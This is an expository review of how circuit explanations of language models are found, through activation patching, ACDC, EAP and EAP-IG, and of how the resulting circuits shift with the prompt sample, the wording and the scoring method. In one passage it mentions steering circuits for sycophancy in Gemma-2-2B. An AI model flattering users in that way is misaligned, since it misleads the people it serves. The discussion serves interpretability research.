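# How circuit explanations of language models depend on data and method: the limits of post-hoc mechanistic interpretability

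## What a circuit explanation is and how one is made

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. It usually studies language models, which are networks that take in text and assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Training sets the model's parameters, but nobody writes down what the resulting parts are for. One way researchers try to work this out is by making circuit explanations. They pick a single behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, look for a small set of internal parts that produces it, and describe what each part contributes.

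Researchers traced the early circuits in language models by hand and began to automate the search in 2023. With either method, someone chooses the prompts, the measure of success and how important a part must be to keep. It therefore matters how much the finished circuit describes the model and how much it reflects those choices.

### The transformer as a graph

Most modern language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the running vector at each position, the residual stream, as a shared communication channel: every component reads from it and adds its own output back in. There are two main kinds of component. An attention head moves information between positions. It gives each token in view a weight (it "attends" to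 some more than others) and carries over a weighted mix of what those positions hold. An MLP block, short for multi-layer perceptron, works on one position at a time and transforms the vector there with a nonlinear function. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the stream after layer ℓ is a plain sum:

h(ℓ) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)]

Here h(0) is the vector for the input token, and each Attn(k) is the sum of the outputs of the heads in layer k.

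This additivity lets researchers redraw the model as a computational graph. Each component's input is the sum of all earlier components' outputs, so researchers can draw an edge from each component to every later one and treat each edge as a separate contribution. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, take attention heads and MLP blocks as the nodes and count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. This 2019 OpenAI model, still the one the field studies most, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The edge count is so high because each head has separate query, key and value inputs. The query and key determine where the head attends, and the value determines what information it carries over. A circuit is a subgraph, usually a very small one, that connects the model's input to its output.

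Researchers must choose how to represent the model as a graph. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes several equivalent representations of the same transformer: one in which researchers intervene on whole nodes, one in which they intervene on single edges, and one that separates every path from input to output. Nodes can also be whole layers or individual neurons, with or without a separate copy for each token position. All of these graphs represent the model's computation correctly, but they differ in which parts a researcher can remove, and so in what a circuit can consist of.

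### Post-hoc interpretability, interpretability by design, and a dispute over the label

Circuit discovery starts from a finished model. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes post-hoc methods from intrinsic interpretability, or interpretability by design. Post-hoc methods apply outside tools to a trained, fixed model. Intrinsic methods build the explanation into the architecture or the training, so that the model computes its answer through parts a person can read. In a concept bottleneck model, for example, one half of the network predicts a list of named concepts, and the other half has to reach its answer from that list alone. Such models often lose accuracy, because the list may omit something the task needs. The survey classes causal interventions on a trained model's components, which include circuit discovery, as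 post-hoc. It says that they track the model's own computation better than methods that fit a simpler substitute to it, but that their results are too fine-grained to combine easily into an account of overall behaviour.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which advocates interpretability by design, argues that ordinary training aims only at prediction, so post-hoc methods look for structures that "were never created". On this view, their failures follow from how models are trained rather than from flaws in particular tools. Taken literally, this is too strong, because training can produce readable structure that nobody aimed for. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers in 2015 and 2016 found single neurons in recurrent networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length, though nobody had trained the networks to have them. But training doesn't guarantee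 such structure, so an analyst who reports it has to show that it is really there.

Researchers disagree about whether mechanistic interpretability is post-hoc. Miller and colleagues call it "a form of post-hoc interpretability", and Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the same word for their own work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reserve "post-hoc" for explanations that merely correlate with what a model does, and treat mechanistic interpretability as a third variety. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) also separates the field from the other two. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view, a network that generalises to new cases already contains an explanation of its behaviour in the internal steps by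 which it computes its answers, and the researcher's job is to extract it. They therefore call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's as well.

The disagreement is partly about the word "post-hoc", which one side uses for when the analysis is done and the other for what it aims to find. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on how language models handle syntax, uses the word in the first sense. It sorts 140 mechanistic papers into analysis before, during and after training, and the last group is by far the largest. In that sense circuit discovery is post-hoc whatever it aims to find. Aiming to find the model's real mechanism is not evidence of having found it, though, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that researchers cannot know in advance whether their explanation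 matches the one inside the network. As evidence of a match, they suggest that the explanation should predict the activations at each layer and still hold when researchers intervene on them. The usual test of a circuit is weaker because it compares only outputs.

### The steps, on one task

The standard test task is indirect object identification (IOI), introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). In this task, a model must finish a sentence with the right name. For example, it should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Choosing the name that appears only once solves the task.

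Making a circuit explanation begins with writing prompts. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates, sentence frames with empty slots, and filled the slots with random names, places and objects. Each of these clean prompts needs a corrupted version that lacks the relevant cue. Wang and colleagues keep the template but insert three unrelated names, so that no answer is correct. Hanna and colleagues replace only the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. Both are reasonable ways to remove the cue, but they remove different information.

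The next step is to choose a measure of how well the model does the task. A model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, before it produces probabilities. The usual measure for IOI is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over more than 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The model scored the right name higher in 99.3% of cases.

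Researchers can now test the parts by activation patching. They run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the value that travels along some edge. Then they run it on the clean prompt, overwrite that one edge with the stored value, let the rest of the computation proceed, and see what happens to the logit difference. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the resulting edge score as

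S(e) = Y(clean prompt, edge e from the corrupted run) − Y(clean prompt, edge e untouched)

where Y is the chosen measure. The numbers in the following example are invented.

| Run on the clean prompt | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Difference | Edge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing patched | 15.0 | 11.5 | 3.5 | – |
| Edge A patched | 14.0 | 11.9 | 2.1 | −1.4 |
| Edge B patched | 14.9 | 11.5 | 3.4 | −0.1 |
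| Edge C patched | 15.2 | 11.3 | 3.9 | +0.4 |

Edge A matters a great deal, because the model loses 40% of its preference for "Mary" without the edge's normal value. Edge B hardly matters. Edge C works against the right answer, since the model does better without it. To turn scores into a circuit, researchers set a threshold and keep the edges whose absolute score exceeds it. At 0.2 the circuit contains A and C, and at 0.5 it contains only A. Before applying the threshold, researchers average each edge's scores over many prompts. If a second prompt gives edge C a score of −0.2, its mean score falls to +0.1 and it no longer passes the 0.2 threshold, even though the model has not changed.

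The next step is to check the selected edges together, because edges that matter one by one may not suffice as a group. Researchers run the clean prompt again, leave the circuit alone and give every edge outside it its value from the corrupted run. Zeros and averages are other possible replacement values. If the behaviour survives, the circuit is faithful. Hanna and colleagues put the result on a common scale:

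faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here m is the circuit's score on the task, b is the full model's score on clean prompts and b′ is its score on corrupted ones. To continue with invented values, if b is 3.5, b′ is 0.1 and m is 3.0, the circuit's faithfulness is 2.9 / 3.4, or 0.85. A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model. They looked for circuits that reached a faithfulness of at least 0.85 with 1 to 2% of the edges.

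The remaining circuit is a list of heads and blocks with arrows between them. The last step is to explain what each head or block does. Researchers form a guess by looking at where a head attends or what it writes into the residual stream, then test the guess with further experiments. Conmy and colleagues, who set out this workflow, note that researchers repeat it several times, with a slightly different dataset or level of detail, until they are satisfied with the explanation.

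### The original IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues did all this by hand in 2022. Their method is no longer current, but their circuit is still the usual point of comparison. They worked backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only the direct route from one head to another part of the model. At the end of the circuit they found three "name mover" heads, which attend to the earlier names and copy the one they attend to most. To check this, they fed the heads vectors for various names. The input name was among the five highest-scoring output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

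The researchers traced the name movers' preference for "Mary" over "John" to four "S-inhibition" heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated subject. The S-inhibition heads depend on other heads that detect the repetition. The complete circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Like the rule, it finds the names, discounts the repeated one, and outputs the other.

The evidence for this circuit was better than most earlier work had offered, and the researchers were candid about its gaps. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, it kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. They also tested a prediction that the circuit suggested. If the model relies on spotting a repeated name, then repeating both names should confuse it. When the researchers added a sentence that mentioned "Mary" again, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time instead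 of 0.7%. However, they studied only attention heads. Removing all the MLP blocks after the first layer made the model unable to do the task, and the circuit does not explain why.

Knocking out all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads, inactive until then, took over the copying. The researchers added eight of these "backup" heads to the circuit. The backups also gave them a reason to test for completeness as well as faithfulness. A circuit that contains everything the model uses should respond as the model does when the same parts are removed from both. Random removals showed no serious mismatch, but a worst-case search found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit's and the model's logit differences up to 3.09 apart, 87% of the original logit difference. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer,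 was about as faithful as the full one, so the faithfulness test could not rule it out.

### Automating the search

Three methods, all a few years old, became the main ways to find edges. Later studies of reliability mostly examine these methods or others derived from them.

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), introduced by Conmy and colleagues in 2023, follows the same steps as the manual procedure. Starting at the output, the algorithm takes one node at a time and tests each edge that leads into it. It patches the edge with its corrupted value and measures how far the output probabilities are from those of the full model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If removing the edge increases the divergence by less than a threshold τ, the algorithm permanently removes it and continues with the smaller graph. On the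 "Greater-Than" task, in which GPT-2 small completes a span of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had also found. Each test runs on the graph left by earlier removals, so the order of testing is another setting of the method, and it affected the result in one of their experiments.

ACDC needs a fresh run of the model for every edge it tests. Méloux and colleagues put the cost of exact scoring at two runs per edge per prompt pair, which for GPT-2 small and 100 pairs comes to about 6.5 million. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, replaces the experiment with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, approximate the effect of patching an edge by

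(corrupted value − clean value) · (gradient of the measure at the clean value)

The gradient gives the rate at which the measure changes under a small change to the edge. Multiplying it by the actual size of the change assumes that this rate stays constant. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge, and researchers keep the k edges with the highest scores. On average over three tasks, EAP recovered the hand-made circuits better than ACDC did. But its scores were rough, and in a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only about a quarter of the variation in the true patching effects (R² = 0.27). Syed and colleagues also concede that the hand-made circuits are imperfect, so agreement with them is an imperfect test of a method.

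The straight-line assumption can fail completely. If the measure is flat at the clean value, the gradient is zero and so is the score, however much a full patch would change the output. EAP-IG, introduced by Hanna and colleagues in 2024, addresses this with integrated gradients. It averages the gradient over several inputs blended from the clean and corrupted prompts, five in their experiments. This takes somewhat longer than EAP and generally gives more faithful circuits. Within the same model, circuit quality varied considerably with the scoring method. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were entirely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. On IOI, with logit difference as the measure, circuits from both EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while those built from true patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

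### What a circuit depends on

Researchers mostly measure how much two circuits differ by Jaccard overlap, also known as intersection over union, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two circuits of 20 edges each have 10 in common, they contain 30 different edges in total, so their overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. The overlap can therefore look low even when circuits share half their edges. Chance is a weak baseline, because two random sets of 20 edges from GPT-2 small would almost never share even one. Hanna and colleagues provide a more useful baseline by comparing circuits for different tasks. Unrelated tasks often had an edge overlap between 0.05 and 0.15, and close variants of one task had an overlap of about 0.4.

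With this vocabulary the main criticism of circuit explanations can take an exact form. Méloux and colleagues write circuit discovery as a function:

C = A({Ŝ(e)}, Λ)

Ŝ(e) is the estimated score of edge e, averaged over a dataset of clean and corrupted prompts. Λ stands for the settings, such as the threshold, and A is the procedure that selects edges. The model enters the formula only through the scores, which also depend on the prompts and the estimation method. A circuit is therefore, in their words, "not solely a product of the model". Miller and colleagues had similarly concluded that when a circuit is then tested for faithfulness, the score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit, because the kind of ablation helps determine the task the circuit has to perform.

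The effect of patching one edge, for one prompt and one corrupted partner, is a fact about the model that anyone can compute exactly. The criticism applies to the step from many such facts to a single subgraph that supposedly explains how the model does IOI. Even so, circuits are not necessarily artefacts. If a circuit came out the same under other reasonable prompts and settings, that would be strong evidence that it describes the model, though whether it was the only valid explanation (its identifiability) would still be open. But a circuit is produced by the model, data and settings together, so it can't be treated as a property of the model until someone has shown that the data and settings don't matter.

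## How the sample of prompts changes the circuit

Researchers who look for an IOI circuit run the model on a sample of prompts and hope to learn how it handles the task in general. Méloux and colleagues treat this as a statistical estimation problem, and measure how much the circuit changes when the prompts change and the model stays the same.

### Circuit discovery as estimation

Their analysis starts from the patching score of a single edge, written S(e, x, x′) to show that it depends on the clean prompt x and its corrupted partner x′ as well as on the edge e. A circuit should cover the whole behaviour, so what researchers want to know is the average score:

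μ(e) = E[S(e, x, x′)], over all pairs (x, x′) in 𝒟

𝒟 stands for the full distribution of prompt pairs that represent the behaviour, and E for the average over it. Nobody can run a model on every sentence that calls for indirect object identification, so researchers take n pairs and use their mean as an estimate:

Ŝ(e) = [S(e, x₁, x′₁) + … + S(e, xₙ, x′ₙ)] / n

These estimates are what the selection rule A, with its settings Λ, turns into the circuit C = A({Ŝ(e)}, Λ).

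More prompts bring Ŝ(e) closer to μ(e), but μ(e) still depends on 𝒟, which reflects what the researcher counts as an instance of the task. The mean can also hide an edge that matters. If an edge raises the logit difference by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its mean effect is zero and the selection rule discards it, even though it affects every prompt.

### How much edge scores vary between prompts

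Méloux and colleagues computed S(e, x, x′) exactly for every edge of GPT-2 small on IOI and Greater-Than to measure how much it varies across prompts. They didn't do the same for larger models because it would have taken too much computation. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of an edge's scores across prompts divided by the absolute value of their mean, was often close to 0.5. At that level, an edge with a mean score of 0.2 would typically score between 0.1 and 0.3, depending on the prompt.

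EAP's estimates were noisier than the exact scores. Their coefficient of variation was often above 1, meaning that the standard deviation exceeded the mean. EAP's scores generally had a smaller absolute spread than the exact ones, but their means were smaller by a larger factor. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the approximation adds its own noise to the natural variation between prompts.

Variation between prompts does not by itself make a circuit unreliable, because researchers average over many prompts. If the prompts are independent, the standard error of the mean, which is the typical distance between Ŝ(e) and μ(e), is

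σ(e) / √n

where σ(e) is the standard deviation of the edge's scores. With a coefficient of variation of 0.5 and 100 prompts, the standard error is 5% of the mean. With a coefficient of 1 it is 10%. Errors of this size would rarely push a strong edge out of a circuit. They matter for an edge whose mean is close to the cutoff.

Averaging also can't correct a systematic error. If EAP underrates an edge on most prompts, adding more prompts will give a more precise estimate of a score that is too low. Two large samples could then produce the same circuit and both leave out an important edge. Agreement between samples is therefore evidence against sampling noise, but not evidence that the scoring method is right.

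### Why a cutoff magnifies small differences

The selection step uses each edge's continuous score to decide whether to include the edge in the circuit. The invented example below has five edges, a cutoff of 0.20, and samples of 25 prompts each. The standard deviation of each edge's score is half its true mean.

| Edge | True mean | Mean in sample 1 | Mean in sample 2 | Selected in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
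| A | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.87 | both |
| B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.41 | both |
| C | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.19 | sample 1 only |
| D | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.21 | sample 2 only |
| E | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | neither |

Each edge's mean score changes by at most 0.06 between the samples, but the circuit changes from {A, B, C} to {A, B, D}. The two circuits share two of four edges, so their Jaccard overlap is 0.5. Keeping the three edges with the highest scores would give the same result, since D would replace C.

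With 25 prompts, the standard error for C and D is about 0.02, twice their distance from the cutoff. With 2,500 prompts it falls to about 0.002, and both edges are about five standard errors from the cutoff, so C would be in nearly every circuit and D in almost none. Only edges within about two standard errors of the cutoff should often enter or leave the circuit when the sample of prompts changes. Quadrupling the number of prompts halves that range.

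A circuit's instability therefore depends on both the noise in the edge scores and the number of edges that score near the cutoff. In a real model with tens of thousands of edges, many may have nearly equal scores. If the strongest edges also change from sample to sample, the sample is too small or the prompts are too varied for one average to represent them.

### What resampling did to real circuits

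Méloux and colleagues tested whole circuits from EAP-IG on IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B (a Meta model with about a billion parameters) and the version of Llama-3.2-1B that Meta trained to follow instructions. They varied the data by bootstrapping the original dataset, generating new datasets and paraphrasing the prompts. In the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique, they drew prompts at random from the original dataset, putting each one back, until the new dataset was as large as the old one. Some prompts therefore appeared several times and others not at all. They ran circuit discovery on each of 100 datasets made this way.

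Circuits found on bootstrap resamples of the prompts had a mean pairwise overlap of 0.561. The mean overlap was 0.790 for circuits found on fresh datasets and 0.799 for those found on paraphrased prompts. These averages combine very different cases, and the effect of paraphrasing depends heavily on which wordings researchers compare. In the table, circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

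| Task | Model | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, fresh datasets | Error, bootstrap | Error, fresh datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
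| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Circuits look much less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, and Méloux and colleagues infer that reliable circuits are harder to find in more capable models. On IOI, though, the gap between the base Llama model and GPT-2 small almost disappears with fresh datasets, where their overlaps are 0.86 and 0.88. Two model sizes from different families are also too few to establish a trend.

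The bootstrap also changed circuits more than fresh data did, which is strange because statisticians use the bootstrap to imitate drawing new samples of the same size, so the two should produce similar variation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to shifts in the prompts. That does not explain why the base Llama model's circuit error on IOI was 0.66 in one experiment and 0.15 in the other. Repeating some prompts and omitting others should not change the error that much. The two experiments probably differed in something besides the resampling, so the gap between 0.561 and 0.790 is not a clean comparison of two kinds of data change.

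Many of the circuits were also very small. The perfect stability of GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement comes from a circuit with a single edge. Excluding that case, the average bootstrap overlap falls to 0.50. For IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the circuits found under various settings had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on 69 to 82% of prompts. Instability in circuits that don't reproduce the behaviour is weak evidence of how stable a working circuit would be. Overlap is also more sensitive to single-edge changes when circuits are small. Two six-edge circuits that differ by one swapped edge have an overlap of 5/7, or 0.71, whereas the same swap between 600-edge circuits would leave it above 0.99.

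These weaknesses do not account for all of the variation between circuits. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has about 20 edges and disagrees with the model on only 11% of prompts, but its bootstrap overlap is still only 0.67. On Greater-Than, the circuits for both Llama models agree with the full model on almost 80% of prompts, yet any two bootstrap circuits share well under half of their combined edges. Any of these circuits, if published from a single dataset, would have included many edges that another sample would have replaced.

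Méloux and colleagues measured estimator instability, which they distinguish from non-identifiability, where even infinitely many prompts would not determine a single circuit. In GPT-2 small, the overlaps sometimes clustered around several values. This would happen if the procedure were switching between a few distinct circuits that all satisfy its criteria, but it could also happen if a handful of borderline edges entered and left the circuit together. The researchers accept that they can't rule out the second explanation.

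Larger samples would help separate the two explanations. If the overlap approached 1 as the number of prompts grew, noise would be the main cause of the changes. Even then, the circuit might not be the only valid one, because a selection rule can pick the same one of several good candidates every time.

### Circuits that stayed nearly the same

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) found much higher stability with the same search method, EAP-IG. They studied how models distinguish living agents from inanimate causes. After "The bridge was inspected by the", a person such as "engineer" is a likely continuation, while after "The bridge was flooded by the", an inanimate cause such as "storm" is likely. They compared the average logit of about 400 to 450 nouns for people with that of a similar number of nouns for inanimate things. They searched for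 circuits in GPT-2 small and in three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters (Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B).

For each model, the researchers repeated the search with three random seeds, each with its own set of 500 prompt pairs. The resulting circuits had overlaps between 0.8 and 1.0 and reached the same faithfulness at the same size. The researchers drew the pairs from pools of more than 4,000, so two random sets would share only about 50 to 60 pairs, which makes the comparison close to a test on new data. Three of the four models are larger than any that Méloux and colleagues tested, which counts against the idea that circuits necessarily become less stable as models grow.

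The conditions favoured stability, since all the prompts followed a single template and reused a limited stock of nouns and verbs. Punzo and colleagues kept only pairs on which the model preferred the right kind of noun for both prompts, which excluded about half of them. They then searched on pairs where this contrast was reasonably strong. Prompts this uniform should yield similar edge scores. The circuits were also large, containing 7 to 13% of all edges in three models, though only 1.74% in Qwen. Size alone does not explain the result, since two random selections of 10% of the edges would have an overlap of only about 0.05. When the researchers changed the expected answers from common nouns to names, the overlap with the original circuits fell to between 0.4 and 0.7. They conclude that they found a robust circuit for this behaviour, but not "*the* circuit for animacy".

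A third result, from *CircuitSteer* (2026), lies between the other two. The paper describes a method that finds circuits among learned features of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, and uses them to change the model's behaviour. Redrawing the examples with a different seed gave an edge overlap of 0.77 for circuits related to toxic text and 0.58 for circuits related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The steering vectors built from these circuits, which are directions added to the model's activations to shift its behaviour, hardly changed. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was between 0.90 and 0.97. The vectors average over many features, so they don't depend much on any one edge. Edge overlap may therefore overstate how much the sample matters for steering, but it is the right measure for claims that a particular edge carries particular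 information.

### Scoring edges by conductance

One way to make circuits more stable is to score edges better. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a method called CEAP, which replaces the integrated gradients in EAP-IG with a quantity called conductance. Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K small steps. At step k, let a(k) be a value that the edge carries, and let g(k) be the gradient of the measure of success with respect to that value. The two scores are

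integrated gradients = [a(K) − a(0)] × [g(0) + … + g(K−1)] / K

conductance = g(0) × [a(1) − a(0)] + … + g(K−1) × [a(K) − a(K−1)]

An edge carries a vector, so each method scores every number in it and adds up the scores. Integrated gradients multiplies how much the value changes in total by the average gradient, weighting every step equally. Conductance weights the gradient at each step by how much the value changes during that step. The two methods give the same score if the value changes at a constant rate, but it usually doesn't inside a transformer.

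In an example from Wu and colleagues, the difference reverses the ranking of two branches whose contributions sum to the output. The input moves from 0 to 3 in three equal steps.

| | Branch 1 | Branch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of the value in each step | 1/3, 1, 1/3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Gradient in each step | 1, 0, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| True effect on the output | 2/3 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 10/9 | 1 |
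| Conductance | 2/3 | 1 |

Branch 1 changes mostly in the second step, when the output doesn't respond to it. Integrated gradients spreads this change evenly over the steps, so it overrates the branch. (The paper prints both integrated-gradients scores three times too large, but their order is unaffected.) Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance always ranks the branches correctly, while integrated gradients can rank them incorrectly. In a transformer, contributions add up in the residual stream, but later layers combine them in more complicated ways, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a correct ranking for the whole model.

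They tested both methods on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two models from the open Pythia family, the larger of which has 2.8 billion parameters. From about 10,000 prompts per task, they drew four sets of 1,000, ran the search on each set and compared the six pairs of circuits. They did this separately for each template because different templates produced different circuits. Across models, tasks and circuit sizes, CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much. They show the gain as curves and give no single average, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.561 of Méloux and colleagues.

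Conductance did not make the circuits consistently more faithful. Wu and colleagues explain that both methods score an edge along the path the full model follows from one prompt to the other. When researchers test a circuit, they freeze everything outside it at corrupted values, so the circuit follows a different path. The experiments also used 200 steps for both methods, whereas Hanna and colleagues used five for EAP-IG. CEAP needs no more computation than EAP-IG at the same number of steps, but a search with 200 steps needs about 40 times as many gradient computations as one with five.

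### Keeping only the edges that most samples agree on

Another approach accepts that scores are noisy and keeps only the parts that survive many resamplings. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, add a guarantee to this idea. Their procedure works with any circuit discovery method. It deletes each example from the dataset at random with probability p, runs the search on what is left, and repeats this 1,000 times. If a component appears in more than a share τ of the runs, it goes into the circuit. If it is absent from more than a share τ, it stays out. In all other cases the procedure abstains, which in practice also leaves the component out. (*CIRCUS* (2026) sorts edges by a similar count, but over different analysis settings instead of different samples.)

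The guarantee covers any change to the dataset of up to r edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

If someone replaces r examples, the random deletion removes all of them with probability pʳ, in which case the search runs on the same data as before. The edits can therefore lower a component's share of the runs by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that started above τ keeps a majority as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least one half, and solving for r gives the formula. Because the shares come from a finite number of runs, Anani and colleagues use a statistical test that makes the guarantee hold with 99.9% confidence.

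Anani and colleagues prove that such edits can't turn a majority for including a component into a majority for excluding it, which is weaker than their theorem's wording that the certified circuit stays unchanged. On the edited dataset, the component's share of the vote could still drop below τ, in which case the procedure would abstain and the component would be left out of the circuit. The guarantee also applies only to the voting procedure, so a single run of EAP-IG on the edited data can still return a different circuit.

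Most of the experiments used image classifiers, with neurons as the components. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the guarantee covers one edit to a set of 50 images. For ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the certified circuits contained 52% fewer neurons than the ordinary ones and recognised their class 95% of the time, compared with 83% for the ordinary ones. For the class "digital watch", the procedure kept neurons that respond to watch faces and abstained on many that respond to hands and wrists, which often appear in the same pictures. However, the full network recognised only 78% of the images. A circuit that does better than the network has not reproduced its behaviour, so these accuracies are not evidence of faithfulness.

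Anani and colleagues also applied the method to GPT-2 small, using 100 prompts per task and EAP-IG to search for circuits. Their circuits matched the perfect accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits with 58% fewer edges on IOI, 75% fewer on Greater-Than and 38% fewer on a harder version of IOI. For each task they reported the best-performing combination of p and τ, which favours their method somewhat. The guarantees covered 9 edits on IOI and 50 on Greater-Than.

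A guarantee against 50 edits to a set of 100 prompts depends on deleting 99% of the prompts in every run. That leaves one prompt on average, and under the deletion rule as written, more than a third of the runs would have none. The test therefore mostly checks whether the search selects an edge when given almost any single prompt. Edges that pass are probably important throughout the dataset, but edges that matter for only some prompts will tend to fail.

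In another test, on ImageNet, Anani and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 40 times with different random deletions and found a mean overlap of 0.973. This suggests that 1,000 runs are enough for a stable vote, but because the images were the same each time, it doesn't show whether new images would give the same circuit. The method takes relatively little compute when researchers can store and reuse the scores for each example. Certifying an image circuit this way took about 2.4 times as long as finding an ordinary one.

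### A minimum standard for reporting

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers who report a circuit also report how much its edges and its error vary under bootstrap resampling. As a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable, they propose a mean pairwise overlap above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. At an overlap of 0.8, two circuits of 90 edges each would have 80 edges in common.

Only one of the eight combinations in Méloux and colleagues' own bootstrap results meets this standard, and its circuit has a single edge. Trivial circuits can easily reach a high overlap, so the overlap means little unless researchers also report the circuit's size and faithfulness. The measure also counts every edge equally. Méloux and colleagues note that a weighted version might reveal a stable core surrounded by weak edges that appear in only some runs, which would be a much less serious problem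 than the raw overlap suggests. The animacy circuits either come close to the standard or exceed it, but that result is based on three runs per model instead of 100.

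## How the wording of prompts changes the circuit

Larger samples reduce noise, but they don't remove differences between wordings. If a model handles two wordings differently, more data only makes the average across them more precise.

Researchers decide which prompt wordings count as the same task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that circuit researchers don't define tasks formally, so in practice "indirect object identification" means whatever prompts the dataset contains. The usual procedure averages edge scores over all these prompts, which makes sense if the model processes them the same way. But the procedure doesn't check whether the model does, and it can't return two circuits if the model doesn't. Wu and colleagues informally describe a task as a set of prompts that a person could solve with a single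 algorithm. Training rewards a model only for predicting the next token, so the model need not group prompts as a person would.

### What an average over two name orders can hide

IOI prompts come in two name orders. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the names run Mary, John, John, Mary with the answer included, a pattern called ABBA. If the sentence begins "When John and Mary" instead, the pattern is BABA. In both cases the answer is the name that appears only once in the prompt, and IOI datasets often mix the two patterns.

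A post on the forum LessWrong, *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, explains how such a mixture can mislead. Suppose intervening on a component changes the output on one set of prompts but not on another. The mean over both sets still shows an effect, so a researcher may conclude that the component matters for the whole task. The invented example below shows how much the logit difference changes when a researcher ablates a component.

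| Component ablated | ABBA prompts | BABA prompts | Mean, 50% ABBA | Mean, 80% ABBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Q | 0.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| R | +1.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.2 |

Only P matters equally in both orders. Q matters in only one, and the model does better on ABBA prompts without R. On an evenly mixed dataset, the three components nevertheless look equally important. If 80% of the prompts are ABBA and the cutoff is 0.5, only P stays in the circuit, even though the model and its response to each prompt are unchanged.

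The post describes this problem in a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a learned direction that some researchers study in place of neurons or heads. The feature seemed important for IOI on the pooled data, but its activations showed that it was involved only in BABA prompts. Similarly, the average effect of steering vectors increased smoothly on a dataset about gun rights, but a significant fraction of individual examples moved the opposite way.

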